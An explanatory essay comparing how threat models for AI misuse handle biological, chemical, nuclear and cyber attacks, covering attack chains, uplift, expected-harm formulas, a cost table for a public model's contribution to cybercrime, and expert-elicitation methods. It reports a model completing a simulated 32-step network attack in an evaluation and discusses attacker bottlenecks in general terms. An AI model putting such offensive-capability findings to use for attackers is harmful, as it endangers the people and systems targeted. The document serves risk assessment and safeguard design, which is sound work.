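# How biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threat models for AI differ

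## What a threat model contains, and how the four kinds of attack differ in outline

A threat model sets out an attacker, a target, the steps between them and the harm that results. Threat models for the misuse of artificial intelligence also identify where an AI system changes any of these. The practice comes from cybersecurity and national security, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Several of those developers now use threat models to decide what to test in a new model and where to put safeguards. Most of the concern is about biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. Policy documents usually group biological, chemical and nuclear weapons with radiological ones (which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion) under the abbreviation CBRN, and treat cyber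 attacks separately.

A single template can describe both a terrorist's attempt to make a pathogen and a criminal's phishing campaign only in broad outline. Both involve someone who means harm, a victim and a series of steps, but they have little else in common. The terrorist may get only one attempt, which takes months of work and has a good chance of failing in the laboratory. The criminal can send a million fraudulent emails to trick people into handing over their passwords, expecting nearly all of them to fail and losing almost nothing when they do.

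### The parts of a threat model

In a threat model of a burglar who works one suburb, the burglar is the actor and the houses are the targets. The attack chain is the series of stages an attacker must complete, in order, from planning to harm. Here, those stages are roughly finding an empty house, getting through the door, finding something worth taking, leaving unseen and selling the goods. Suppose only three stages are in doubt, and the burglar finds an empty house 90% of the time, gets through the door 10% of the time and leaves unseen 90% of the time. The success probability, the chance that one attempt completes the whole chain, is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 8%. The door is the bottleneck, the stage that most limits the attack's chance of success.

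If the burglar had an app that picked out empty houses without error, the chance of success would rise from about 8% to 9%. An app that doubled the chance of getting through the door would raise it to 16%. Uplift is the improvement an attacker gets from an AI system over what the same attacker could do without it, and which step it improves matters more than how impressive the help looks. Analysts identify bottlenecks differently. Rodriguez and colleagues, who studied more than 12,000 cyber incidents involving AI, count any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's resources, so one attack can have several. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, prefer to use each step's likelihood of success, partly because they suspect that likelihood carries over between domains better than cost does.

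The other parts concern total harm. Attack volume is the number of attempts made in a year, and severity is the harm done by one successful attack. Multiplying volume, success probability and severity gives expected harm, usually per year. The baseline is the level of risk without the AI system, like the burglaries the suburb would have suffered anyway. Analysts have to estimate it before they can say anything about uplift. In cybersecurity, they can check their estimate against experience. Murray and colleagues planted false figures for three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and the expert objected to all three. One reviewer is a small sample, but it is hard to imagine running the same check on a nuclear scenario.

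The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks for much the same elements in its draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It has developers write "threat profiles" before they train a model, covering who the actor is, what chain of tasks leads to harm, how the model's abilities bear on each task, and what the harm would be. One ability can belong in several profiles, so the number of possible profiles grows fast. For instance, a criminal gang and a government would use automated discovery of software flaws quite differently. Murray and colleagues count 560 scenarios when they combine standard lists of cyber attackers, targets and attack types, and their companion study models nine.

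Aggregate harm is the yearly total from many separate attacks, none of which need be large, while a single-event catastrophe is very large harm from one attack. The totals can be equal, since a thousand burglaries may cost a town as much as one emptied bank vault. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether uplift should refer to the combined effect of many novices or to the help that one actor gets towards a very large attack. Attacks also differ in their detection window, the time in which someone can notice an attack and still do something about it. A neighbour who sees a burglar's torch moving about upstairs can still call the police, but a call made after the goods are sold achieves little.

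Researchers measure uplift most directly with an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have AI help with people who do not on the same task. In the burglary example, two groups of volunteers would try to open the same type of lock, one of them with an AI assistant. The choice of volunteers matters a great deal, since locksmiths would gain nothing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the same point about real trials, whose results depend on the people and resources involved, and therefore on the attacker the researchers had in mind. For cyber attacks, evaluators can also test a model's attack ability on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. Developers compare such results with a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability at which they must add safeguards.

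*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI use the term "risk modelling" instead of "threat modelling", because a threat model implies that someone intends harm and some AI risks involve no such person. This objection does not apply to deliberate attacks.

### Barriers of information, materials and practice

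The burglar may fail at the door for different reasons. Not knowing how the lock works is a barrier of information, and a good manual removes it. Lacking the tools is a barrier of materials, and a manual doesn't help with that. But a burglar may also have the tools and know the manual by heart, yet lack the feel for picking locks that comes from practice. This is a barrier of tacit skill, which is practical ability learned by doing and hard to pass on in writing.

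The distinction matters because a chatbot provides information. A capable chatbot is alarming if information is all an attacker lacks. If the attacker also needs controlled materials and practical skill, it may help little, or may help with one stage only for the attacker to fail at the next. NIST divides the barriers to chemical and biological attacks into technical ones, including tacit knowledge, and operational ones, such as facilities, equipment, money and time. It expects models to help more readily with writing a laboratory protocol than with acquiring specialised equipment, and it warns that an actor who overcomes the technical barriers alone may still do limited damage.

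Tacit skill falls somewhere between the two. An assistant that watched the burglar's hands through a phone camera and corrected them would be more than a manual but less than a teacher. NIST counts laboratory troubleshooting, including help that goes beyond text, among the ways models might lower technical barriers, so fewer skills may count as unteachable as the tools improve. NIST also has a category for motivational barriers, such as fear of being identified or the belief that the project is too difficult. A model could weaken these without teaching anyone anything, by making a complicated project look manageable or by removing the need for accomplices.

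Cyber attacks differ from the other three kinds in how much of the work AI could do itself. Chin points out that they can take place entirely in the digital domain and that, in theory, AI agents could carry one out with no human involved. In laboratory work, by contrast, AI can mostly only advise.

### The four domains in outline

The differences look like this in rough form. The times are orders of magnitude at best, since nobody can clock attacks that never happened.

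| Domain | Main bottleneck | Number of attempts | Typical attacker | How harm grows | Time from start to harm | Past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Hands-on laboratory skill, then materials and equipment | Very few | States; small groups or individuals, some with scientific training | By contagion, if the agent passes between people | Months to years | Very little |
| Chemical | Materials, production and delivery in quantity | Few | States; organised violent groups | With the amount released and the number of people exposed | Weeks to years | Some, mostly from state use |
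| Nuclear | Fissile material | Almost none outside state programmes | States | Nearly all at once, from one explosion | Years | No terrorist attack; two wartime uses |
| Cyber | Labour for common crime, rare expertise for well-defended targets | Very many | Criminals after money; state operators | By adding up over many victims, sometimes by self-spreading software | Minutes to months | Plentiful but patchy |

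Biological attacks are rare, and analysts usually look for the obstacle in laboratory work. NIST's sample profiles of non-state attackers range from an organised violent group with some funding, to a single person with advanced scientific training, to a lone actor with little expertise or money. The domain is frightening because a transmissible agent keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped, so the harm can be out of proportion to the effort. There are few past attacks to calibrate against. Chin cites the anthrax mailed to American targets in 2001 as a precedent. It killed five people and infected 17 others, and the perpetrator had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to use it. Murray and colleagues treat the lack of recent attacks as informative, because it puts an upper bound on the harm so far.

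Chemical attacks share much of this profile, including the need for materials and competent handling. The big difference is that a chemical agent does not multiply in its victims, so the damage depends on how much the attacker releases and how many people are nearby. Biological agents that do not pass between people behave similarly, and NIST puts them in the same scenario as chemical ones, a release over a crowded area. NIST thinks that some actors already have a high chance of success along certain chemical pathways without a model's help, so a model adds less for them.

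Nuclear weapons depend on fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Producing it takes industrial facilities, and states guard their stocks, so advice is a poor substitute for the material itself. No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon, and the only two wartime uses were by the United States in 1945. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets out the steps of a nuclear attack for studies of people without expertise. After the choice of weapon and target, most of the steps are logistical: acquiring resources, transporting them, crossing a border and staying protected. The framework limits its scenarios to attacks with at least 100 casualties. That minimum excludes nothing important in the nuclear case, but it would leave out the anthrax letters, which killed or infected 22 people,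 and any single phishing email.

Attempted cyberattacks are too numerous to count, and the attackers are too varied to fit one profile. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a five-step scale that runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They also divide uplift into a higher chance of success, more attacks, and access to richer or better-defended victims. The bottleneck changes along the scale. A petty criminal lacks time, while a group trying to break into a hardened system lacks people who can find unknown flaws. Harm mostly accumulates one victim at a time, though NIST observes that worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, caused several of the costliest attacks on record. Data are plentiful but imprecise. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing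 AI Safety Thresholds*, cite 859,532 complaints to the FBI in 2024 and an estimate of annual worldwide damage with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

### Three views on the template

Researchers disagree about how threat models should handle differences this large. One view is that a single template works for every domain, because any attack has a volume, a success probability and a severity, and only the numbers change. Anterola and colleagues take this view of cyber and biological risk, though they concede that the biological evidence is still too thin to yield a number. Another view is that the domains need separate templates, because a model built around frequent, well-recorded crimes has little data to draw on when the attack is a rare physical project. A third view sorts threats by structure rather than weapon, asking for instance whether harm spreads by itself and whether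 a human has to be involved. Chin scores AI risks on seven such dimensions and gives CBRN and cyber attacks the same value on six.

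## The case for one template: volume, success and severity

Developers' capability thresholds do not all measure the same thing. Anterola and colleagues compared three companies' policies on cyber attacks and found that OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, Google DeepMind's describes additional harm, and Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold. The mismatch is worse across domains, because nobody can say whether a good score on a hacking test is more alarming than a good score on a virology test. As a remedy, *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using expected harm as the measure for misuse thresholds.

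A developer with one safety budget has to weigh threats as different as a pathogen and a phishing email against each other, and a common unit makes the comparison explicit. Other industries already work this way. Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where the US regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

### The formula and its parts

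Suppose burglars try 1,000 houses a year in the suburb, succeed 8% of the time and take $5,000 on each success. The suburb should expect 80 burglaries and $400,000 of losses. In symbols:

E[H] = N × P × h

For any weapon, expected harm E[H] equals N × P × h, where N is attack volume, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is severity, the average harm per success in whatever unit suits the domain. N attempts produce N × P successes on average, and multiplying by h gives the expected harm.

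A rare attack has a small N. Suppose an attack is attempted once every fifty years, has a 5% chance of success and would kill a million people if it succeeded. N is then 0.02 attempts a year, and expected harm is 0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. Actual deaths would be zero in nearly every year, so the figure is useless as a forecast for any particular year, but an insurer pricing the risk over centuries would still want it.

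To get P, an analyst multiplies the probabilities of each stage in the attack chain, with each probability assuming that the earlier stages succeeded. A burglar who has got through the door has shown some skill, and probably has a better chance of leaving unseen than a burglar picked at random. Where an attacker has alternative routes, the chance of success is one minus the chance that every route fails. If a burglar has a 10% chance at the door and, independently, a 20% chance at the back window, both fail 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time, so the burglar gets in 28% of the time.

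To find the harm that AI causes, Anterola and colleagues subtract the baseline from the harm with AI, for each type of attack separately, and add up the differences:

ΔE[H] = Σ (N_AI × P_AI × h_AI − N_0 × P_0 × h_0)

Δ means "change in", Σ means "add up over all types of attack", and the subscripts mark values with and without AI. Because the terms multiply, an AI system that raised volume, success and severity by 10% each would raise harm by about 33%.

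The last piece is the release condition, the terms on which people can access the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a number s. They set s at 1 for a public API, which lets anyone use the model over the internet, at 2 for open weights, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, and below 1 for restricted access. To calculate s, they multiply the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability the safeguards leave intact, how fast an attacker can work and how often misuse escapes detection, then add an allowance for leaks, such as theft of the model. The same model can therefore pass under one release condition and fail under another, whereas a threshold on ability alone would give the same result under both.

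### From the formula to a procedure

Murray and colleagues turn the formula into a six-step method. An analyst chooses scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a type of attack, and breaks each one into quantities someone could plausibly estimate. Murray and colleagues split volume into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes, because AI could affect them separately. An easier crime draws in more people, while a faster one lets each person commit it more often. The third step is to estimate every quantity for a world without AI, using historical rates and incident reports where these exist.

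The analyst then picks a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, for each quantity that AI might change. A suitable benchmark is one that current models have not mastered, that other researchers accept and that is relevant to the stage in question. Domain experts then estimate, for example, how likely a crime group is to develop a certain kind of malware if it has full access to a model and a given task is the hardest that model can do. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which produces a curve relating test performance to real-world probability. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the total each time, which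 gives a spread of possible harms instead of a single figure.

Modellers must judge how finely to divide a scenario. Narrow stages are easier to match to a benchmark and show where defenders should concentrate. But narrow stages will miss some of the routes that real attackers take, and experts may each picture a different route when they answer. Multiplying their answers can then give a result for an attack that none of them had in mind.

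Murray and colleagues intend the method for all the risks that the European Union's code of practice calls systemic, which include CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. They reason that each involves an actor, an event that divides into steps and a measurable harm. They do not claim that the method suits diffuse effects like labour market disruption. So far they have tested it in depth only on cyber attacks.

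Murray and colleagues also concede that their method probably understates total harm when rare disasters cause much of it, because the experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about the average. They would model such disasters separately. This is a large exception for a method meant to cover pandemics, and it matters more outside cyber.

The Frontier Model Forum's threat-modelling steps require much less. An analyst identifies the actor, sets out the attack chain, finds the bottleneck and builds a scenario from the result. None of these steps is specific to computers, so an analyst could follow them for a nerve agent as easily as for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Someone who distrusts all the arithmetic could accept one template in this weaker sense.

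### Pricing a public model's contribution to cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, assuming anyone could use it through a public API. They start with a baseline of about $500 billion a year in worldwide cyber harm, taken from outside research. They divide it among ten types of attack and estimate what AI would add to each.

| Type of attack | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Loss per success | Extra attempts with AI | Success of extra attempts | Added harm a year |
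|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 10% | $20,000 | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | 15% | 20% | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $12.0 billion |
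| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 50% | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $6.0 billion |
| Unknown software flaws, hardened targets | 2,500 | 20% | $50 million | 5% | 1% | $0.06 billion |
| Attacks through a supplier | 700 | 10% | $500 million | 5% | 1% | $0.18 billion |
| Critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $0.01 billion |
| National-scale compromise | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | 2% | 0.1% | under $0.01 billion |

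In the first row, 10% of 80 million phishing attempts succeed without AI, and each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. AI adds 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed, so there are 1.92 million more successes and $19.2 billion in added damage. The added damage across all ten rows is $67.9 billion. The low-skill, high-volume attacks in the first four rows account for $49.65 billion of that, or 73%. In the last four rows, the added attempts succeed less often than existing ones because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI would tempt less skilled people into elite attacks and that most of them would fail.

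Only one figure in the table comes from testing an AI system. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six out of ten trials run by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Anterola and colleagues use that 60% in the two rows for large firms. Those rows add $18 billion to the total. No other row depends on the test, so a model that never completed the attack would still get a total of about $49.9 billion. The headline figure therefore depends more on assumptions about phishing and fraud than on how well the model hacks.

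Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of attempts, the success rates, the losses, the extra volume and the release multipliers are their own priors, meaning starting guesses that await better evidence. They chose the ten rows to add up to $500 billion, and they say that the dominance of low-skill crime is therefore a modelling choice. The total added harm also scales directly with the baseline. It would be $13.6 billion at the low end of the baseline's 90% interval ($100 billion) and $135.8 billion at the high end ($1 trillion).

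Two details in the calculation matter about as much as the baseline. First, the table counts only damage from the extra attempts and assumes existing criminals keep their old success rates. If they also had the higher rates in the first six rows, the same inputs would give roughly $164 billion. Second, Anterola and colleagues multiply stage-by-stage probabilities for a break-in at a large firm and get 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the simulated network. They don't resolve the discrepancy. Using 8.4% in the table instead would cut the total to about $52 billion.

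The calculation also assumes that AI gives defenders no help, though a model that finds software flaws can help people fix them too. Anterola and colleagues test this assumption by reducing the low-skill harm in the first four rows, where they judge defensive AI to be most mature. Reducing that harm by 25%, 50% and 75% lowers the total from $67.9 billion to about $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion and $30.7 billion. Eliminating it would leave about $18.25 billion.

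All of these totals are far above the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference line. They borrow it from a Californian law, where it applies to a single incident, so here it is only a rough benchmark. To reduce $67.9 billion to $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows (1 ÷ 67.9), or to about 7% with the low baseline and 0.7% with the high one. Anterola and colleagues present this as a target for auditors and do not claim that any existing safeguard meets it.

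The paper's estimate for trusted access, where the developer vets its customers, does fall below the threshold, at $0.32 billion. The vetting multipliers run from 0.001 for the least skilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for state operators, who can pose as legitimate users. Because vetting removes nearly all the petty criminals, attacks on large firms become the largest part of the remaining total, at about half. But the multipliers are guesses too, and if they were all a little over three times too low, trusted access would also exceed the threshold.

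Anterola and colleagues find that public access fails the test under every baseline and every defensive offset they try, and they make strong claims only about that result. They do not use the test to decide when a developer should act. The lowest trigger they propose is that a model completes the simulated attack at all, and they say this trigger would stand even if the dollar figures changed. So even in the domain with the most data, the formula explains why a threshold matters but does not determine where to set it.

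### Nine cyber risk models

Anterola and colleagues guessed most of their inputs themselves. In their companion study, Murray and colleagues instead apply the six-step method to nine scenarios: amateur phishing, data breaches using bought passwords, theft of login details for resale, attacks that knock a service offline, ransomware against small firms, ransomware against large firms, sabotage of small infrastructure sites, sabotage of large ones, and espionage by a leading state. They calculate the expected annual loss in each scenario by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success.

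The cyber threat models estimate the chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts intruders' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to another. They include only the tactics whose failure would make the whole attack fail. Baseline values come from public statistics and case studies, mostly from before criminals took up AI widely, and a specialist reviewed each model. The models then link the quantities to two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench contains hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench contains real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the phishing estimates are based on tests of other skills.

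Expert time was the main constraint. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, ransomware against small firms, each specialist had to supply about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as each of five invented security specialists, and one human expert checked the output for implausible values. Each simulation run took all its values from a single expert, so that no run mixed optimistic and pessimistic estimates from different experts.

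Murray and colleagues report results for two levels of AI, the best performance on the benchmarks as of October 2025 and a hypothetical system that can do every task. At the 2025 level, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. The estimates rose again at the hypothetical level. None of the four factors drove the increase across all scenarios, and more skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than amateurs.

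The paired scenarios test whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger victims. For ransomware, there was no clear sign that it does. For infrastructure, the number of attackers targeting large sites grew faster than the number targeting small ones, mostly at the hypothetical level.

Expected harm fell at the 2025 level in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. One reason the simulated experts gave was that current AI tools would slow down or mislead skilled operators. Murray and colleagues also trace the fall to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the lopsided baseline ranges. This difference lowers the average even if AI has no effect, so the fall does not establish that AI hinders spies.

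Human specialists and simulated experts both estimated one scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human specialists' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human estimates of the total increase were in places more than ten times higher. If the same gap holds for the other eight scenarios, those scenarios understate the risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

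### Whether the numbers are worth having

These precise figures rest largely on guesswork, as supporters of a single template mostly accept. They argue that any judgement about risk involves the same guesses, and that writing them down lets experts, as Murray and colleagues put it, "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". If one analyst says that a model significantly helps ransomware gangs and another denies it, they may disagree about the number of gangs, the chance of a break-in or the size of the ransom, or they may only mean different things by "significantly". Anyone who doubts the $67.9 billion figure can find the row they object to, change it and see whether the conclusion still holds.

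Numerical estimates can also be checked against data in a way that adjectives cannot. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If yearly estimates of real damage showed no change, that would be strong evidence against the model. In one of their ransomware scenarios, they expect that once AI masters BountyBench, each gang will launch many more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data, enough for firms that track cybercrime to see the increase. It would still be hard to tell which AI model caused which change in the crime figures, because AI systems keep improving while the figures change.

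The value of this reply depends on whether experts can resolve the disagreements they find. The nine specialists differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about the probability of completing a given tactic. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a count has no upper limit. Still, two of the formula's three terms, volume and severity, are such quantities. Crime reports and insurance claims could narrow the range for ransomware over time, but there would be no such records for biological attacks. When Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological attacks, they put no values on volume or severity.

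## The case for separate templates

Analysts can write expected harm as volume times success probability times severity for both phishing and pathogens. The case for separate templates is that the three terms mean different things in the two domains and cannot be estimated in the same way. Analysts can measure them for phishing, but for a pathogen they have to make judgements about attacks that have never happened. Nobody seems to have defended this view in full in print, though parts of it appear in work on biological risk, industry thresholds and nuclear reactor safety.

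### Two threats with the same expected harm

Compare an online fraud with a plot to cause a catastrophe, using invented numbers.

| | Online fraud | Catastrophic plot |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000,000 | 0.01 (one a century) |
| Chance of success | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harm per success | $100,000 | $1 trillion |
| Successes a year | 1,000 | 0.0001 (one in 10,000 years) |
| Expected harm a year | $100 million | $100 million |

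If AI raised the fraud's chance of success by 20%, the number of victims would rise from 1,000 to 1,200 a year. Chance alone typically moves a yearly count of 1,000 by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so the rise would stand out, provided that victims report a fairly steady share of the crimes. Banks and police could see it within a year or two, and an analyst who had predicted a rise of 2% or 200% would learn that the forecast was wrong.

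Suppose AI raises the plot's chance of success from 1% to 10%. Expected harm rises by $900 million a year, which is 45 times the $20 million that AI added to the fraud. Yet the chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe only falls from 99.9% to 99%, and an analyst would need about 3,000 years without one to rule out the higher rate with 95% confidence. If AI instead made attempts ten times as frequent, there would be a plot about every ten years and the police might catch one, whereas a higher chance of success would produce no such evidence.

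Errors in the inputs are just as hard to find. If experts put the plot's chance of success anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, its expected harm ranges from $10 million to $1 billion a year, and events in their lifetimes are unlikely to narrow the estimate.

The terms also change meaning. A million attempts is a count, but a hundredth of an attempt a year is the chance that someone will decide to try, which depends on the intentions of a handful of people. The $100,000 is an average over many real losses, while the $1 trillion is an estimate for one imagined event, and the real loss might be a tenth or ten times as large.

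### Applying the formula to biology

Anterola and colleagues ran into these problems when they applied the same six steps to biological weapons as to cyber attacks. They defined a range of attackers, from novices with a basic science education to state programmes, kept a civilian population as the target and measured harm in casualties. They then divided the attack into six stages and labelled each with its main type of barrier. Information is the main barrier only in planning, while the later stages are limited mainly by physical access, practical skill or institutional controls.

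The baseline was difficult to estimate. For cyber attacks, analysts can consult breach reports and databases of software flaws. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues found that volume is effectively zero, that nobody has observed success along the full chain, and that severity is a hypothetical number of casualties. They mean sophisticated modern attacks, since the anthrax letters of 2001 succeeded on a much smaller scale. They call the difference from cyber "one of kind, not degree". This slightly overstates the contrast, because most of their cyber inputs were guesses too, though records of fraud and ransomware could one day replace those.

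The exercise produced no usable threshold, but Anterola and colleagues describe how one would work. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The developer would have to act if the 90th-percentile result exceeded a preset ratio, such as a doubling of the attacker's chance of success, and if the gains were concentrated in the stages that depend on materials and practical skill. The expert estimates do not exist yet. Biology also lacks an equivalent of the simulated corporate network, meaning a test that covers the whole chain, that other researchers accept, and that models have not already mastered.

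The proposed trigger is a ratio, and the algebra explains why that is attractive. If AI changes only the chance of success, volume and severity cancel:

(N × P_AI × h) ÷ (N × P_0 × h) = P_AI ÷ P_0

An analyst can therefore claim that AI doubles the risk without knowing how many people will try or how many would die. But doubling the risk of the plot above means one catastrophe in 5,000 years instead of one in 10,000, and the ratio doesn't show whether that increase matters. If AI also leads more people to try, the number of attempts rises and no longer cancels out.

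A separate template for rare attacks would probably specify an attacker, assume that the attacker tries, and estimate the change in the chance of success. Anthropic's current policy on chemical and biological weapons already takes a partly similar approach. According to Anterola and colleagues, it requires that a developer should make a compelling argument that there is no significant increase in the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. The policy sets no yearly total and does not fix the tests in advance.

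Anterola and colleagues still favour a single template, and they think the missing numbers show which evidence to collect next. Biosecurity researchers already question experts about hypothetical attackers, but they lack a single exercise that covers every stage, states its baseline and is accepted by several companies. Such an exercise would provide a probability of success, but not the number of people who will attempt an attack.

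### Many novices or one planner

In its February 2026 report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum finds that companies' thresholds mostly concern whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise. The Forum does not settle whether to judge that help by its effect on one actor planning a large attack or on a population of novices, who together might upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

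In the invented fraud, AI raises the chance of success by 20%, from 1 in 1,000 to 1.2 in 1,000 per attempt. Hardly anyone would call that significant help to one person, and a trial with a few dozen volunteers would not detect it. The harm appears only when all the attempts are added up. The catastrophic plot involves only one group, so all that matters is whether the model gets that group past its bottleneck.

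When the threat comes from many typical users, an evaluator needs to know the model's average effect on them and how many there are. An average can be misleading when the threat is a planner, because the evaluator then needs to know what the most capable and determined user could do. If a model makes no difference to 99 volunteers but enables the hundredth to succeed at a task they would otherwise have failed, the average barely changes, even though that volunteer may represent the entire threat.

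However, the distinction does not cleanly separate cyber from biology. The Frontier Model Forum draws it entirely within cyber, where a state team may be preparing to attack a power grid while thousands of people run scams. The Forum also observes that frameworks generally have no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, though these may be the most capable of causing great harm.

Biological thresholds also mostly concern novices. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), companies agree on asking whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, which is almost the same wording as for cyber. Small chances could add up here too. If 10,000 hostile novices each had a one-in-a-million chance of success every year, one would succeed about once a century, a hundred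 times as often as the plot in the table. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that information alone may not be enough for a novice, who also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. A would-be phisher has no comparable obstacle, so "significantly enable" is much harder to meet in biology.

### Partial defences, and the cost of separation

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes fairly close to defending separate templates outright. It argues that each severe risk is unique in its sources, timeline and harms, and in the thresholds and responses that follow. It mainly contrasts CBRN weapons, which cause catastrophic events, with misinformation, whose harm compounds. The harm from most cybercrime also compounds, so the argument applies at least partly to cyber threats.

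*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats biological weapons made with AI's help as a qualitatively different class of threat, partly because pathogens copy themselves and can spread around the world. This is a weaker argument for a boundary between CBRN and cyber than it first appears, because it also separates biological weapons from chemical and nuclear ones, and computer worms copy themselves too.

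Some researchers build models for a single domain. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) covers only cyber and uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors leading to it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that such a network can include defenders' countermeasures, and that analysts can update it with evidence from tests and incidents. That suits a domain with a steady supply of incidents, but the initial probabilities are hard to set where there have been few.

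*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that cybersecurity specialists use "threat modelling" to mean identifying threats to a system and the consequences for its stakeholders, while people who manage AI risk sometimes use it for the threats that an AI system poses to society. A hospital's network has an owner who can list its weak points and fix them one by one, but nobody can do that for a population exposed to a new pathogen.

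Separate templates would make comparison harder. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on which type of model suits which AI risk. They warn that when groups model even the same scenario with different structures, comparing the results is itself a challenge. A developer with one safety budget would have to weigh a dollar total for phishing against a ratio for pathogens.

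Separate templates would still allow rough comparison. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the UK's National Risk Register, which plots threats from pandemics to cyber attacks on one chart using broad bands of likelihood and impact. The bands don't require a precise figure, though the band chosen for a rare attack is also a guess.

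### The reply from industries with rare disasters

Defenders of a single template can point out that nuclear engineers calculate the odds of accidents they have rarely seen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes their usual method, which combines a fault tree, which traces an accident back to its root causes, with an event tree, which maps the possible outcomes once something goes wrong. Jackson and colleagues trace the approach to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which divided a catastrophic failure into smaller, observable events and combined their probabilities.

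Suppose an accident happens only if a pump fails, its backup also fails, and the operators miss both failures. If the pump fails once in 1,000 uses, the backup fails in one of every 100 of those cases, and the operators miss one in 100 of the double failures, the accident happens once in ten million uses. Nobody could measure that rate directly, but engineers can test pumps by the thousand. Similarly, researchers can estimate the probability of a complete biological attack without having seen one, if they can measure each stage.

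This works for part of the chain, since researchers can time volunteers on harmless laboratory tasks much as engineers test pumps. But the method assumes that analysts can list the ways of failing in advance, and Jackson and colleagues think AI systems fit that assumption poorly without significant adaptation. Experts could fill the gaps, but the same paper notes that they struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which proposes applying the reactor methods to AI, lists rare, high-consequence events among the difficulties and uses probability bands instead of exact figures.

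In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths, using an event tree modelled on reactor safety studies. According to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of a later review, the tree had 17 stages, which included terrorists' decisions and government responses, and every option at each stage had a probability. Experts supplied thousands of these probabilities. The largest tree for a single agent contained 192,928 scenarios. A computer recalculated each agent's tree 500 times using randomly drawn values.

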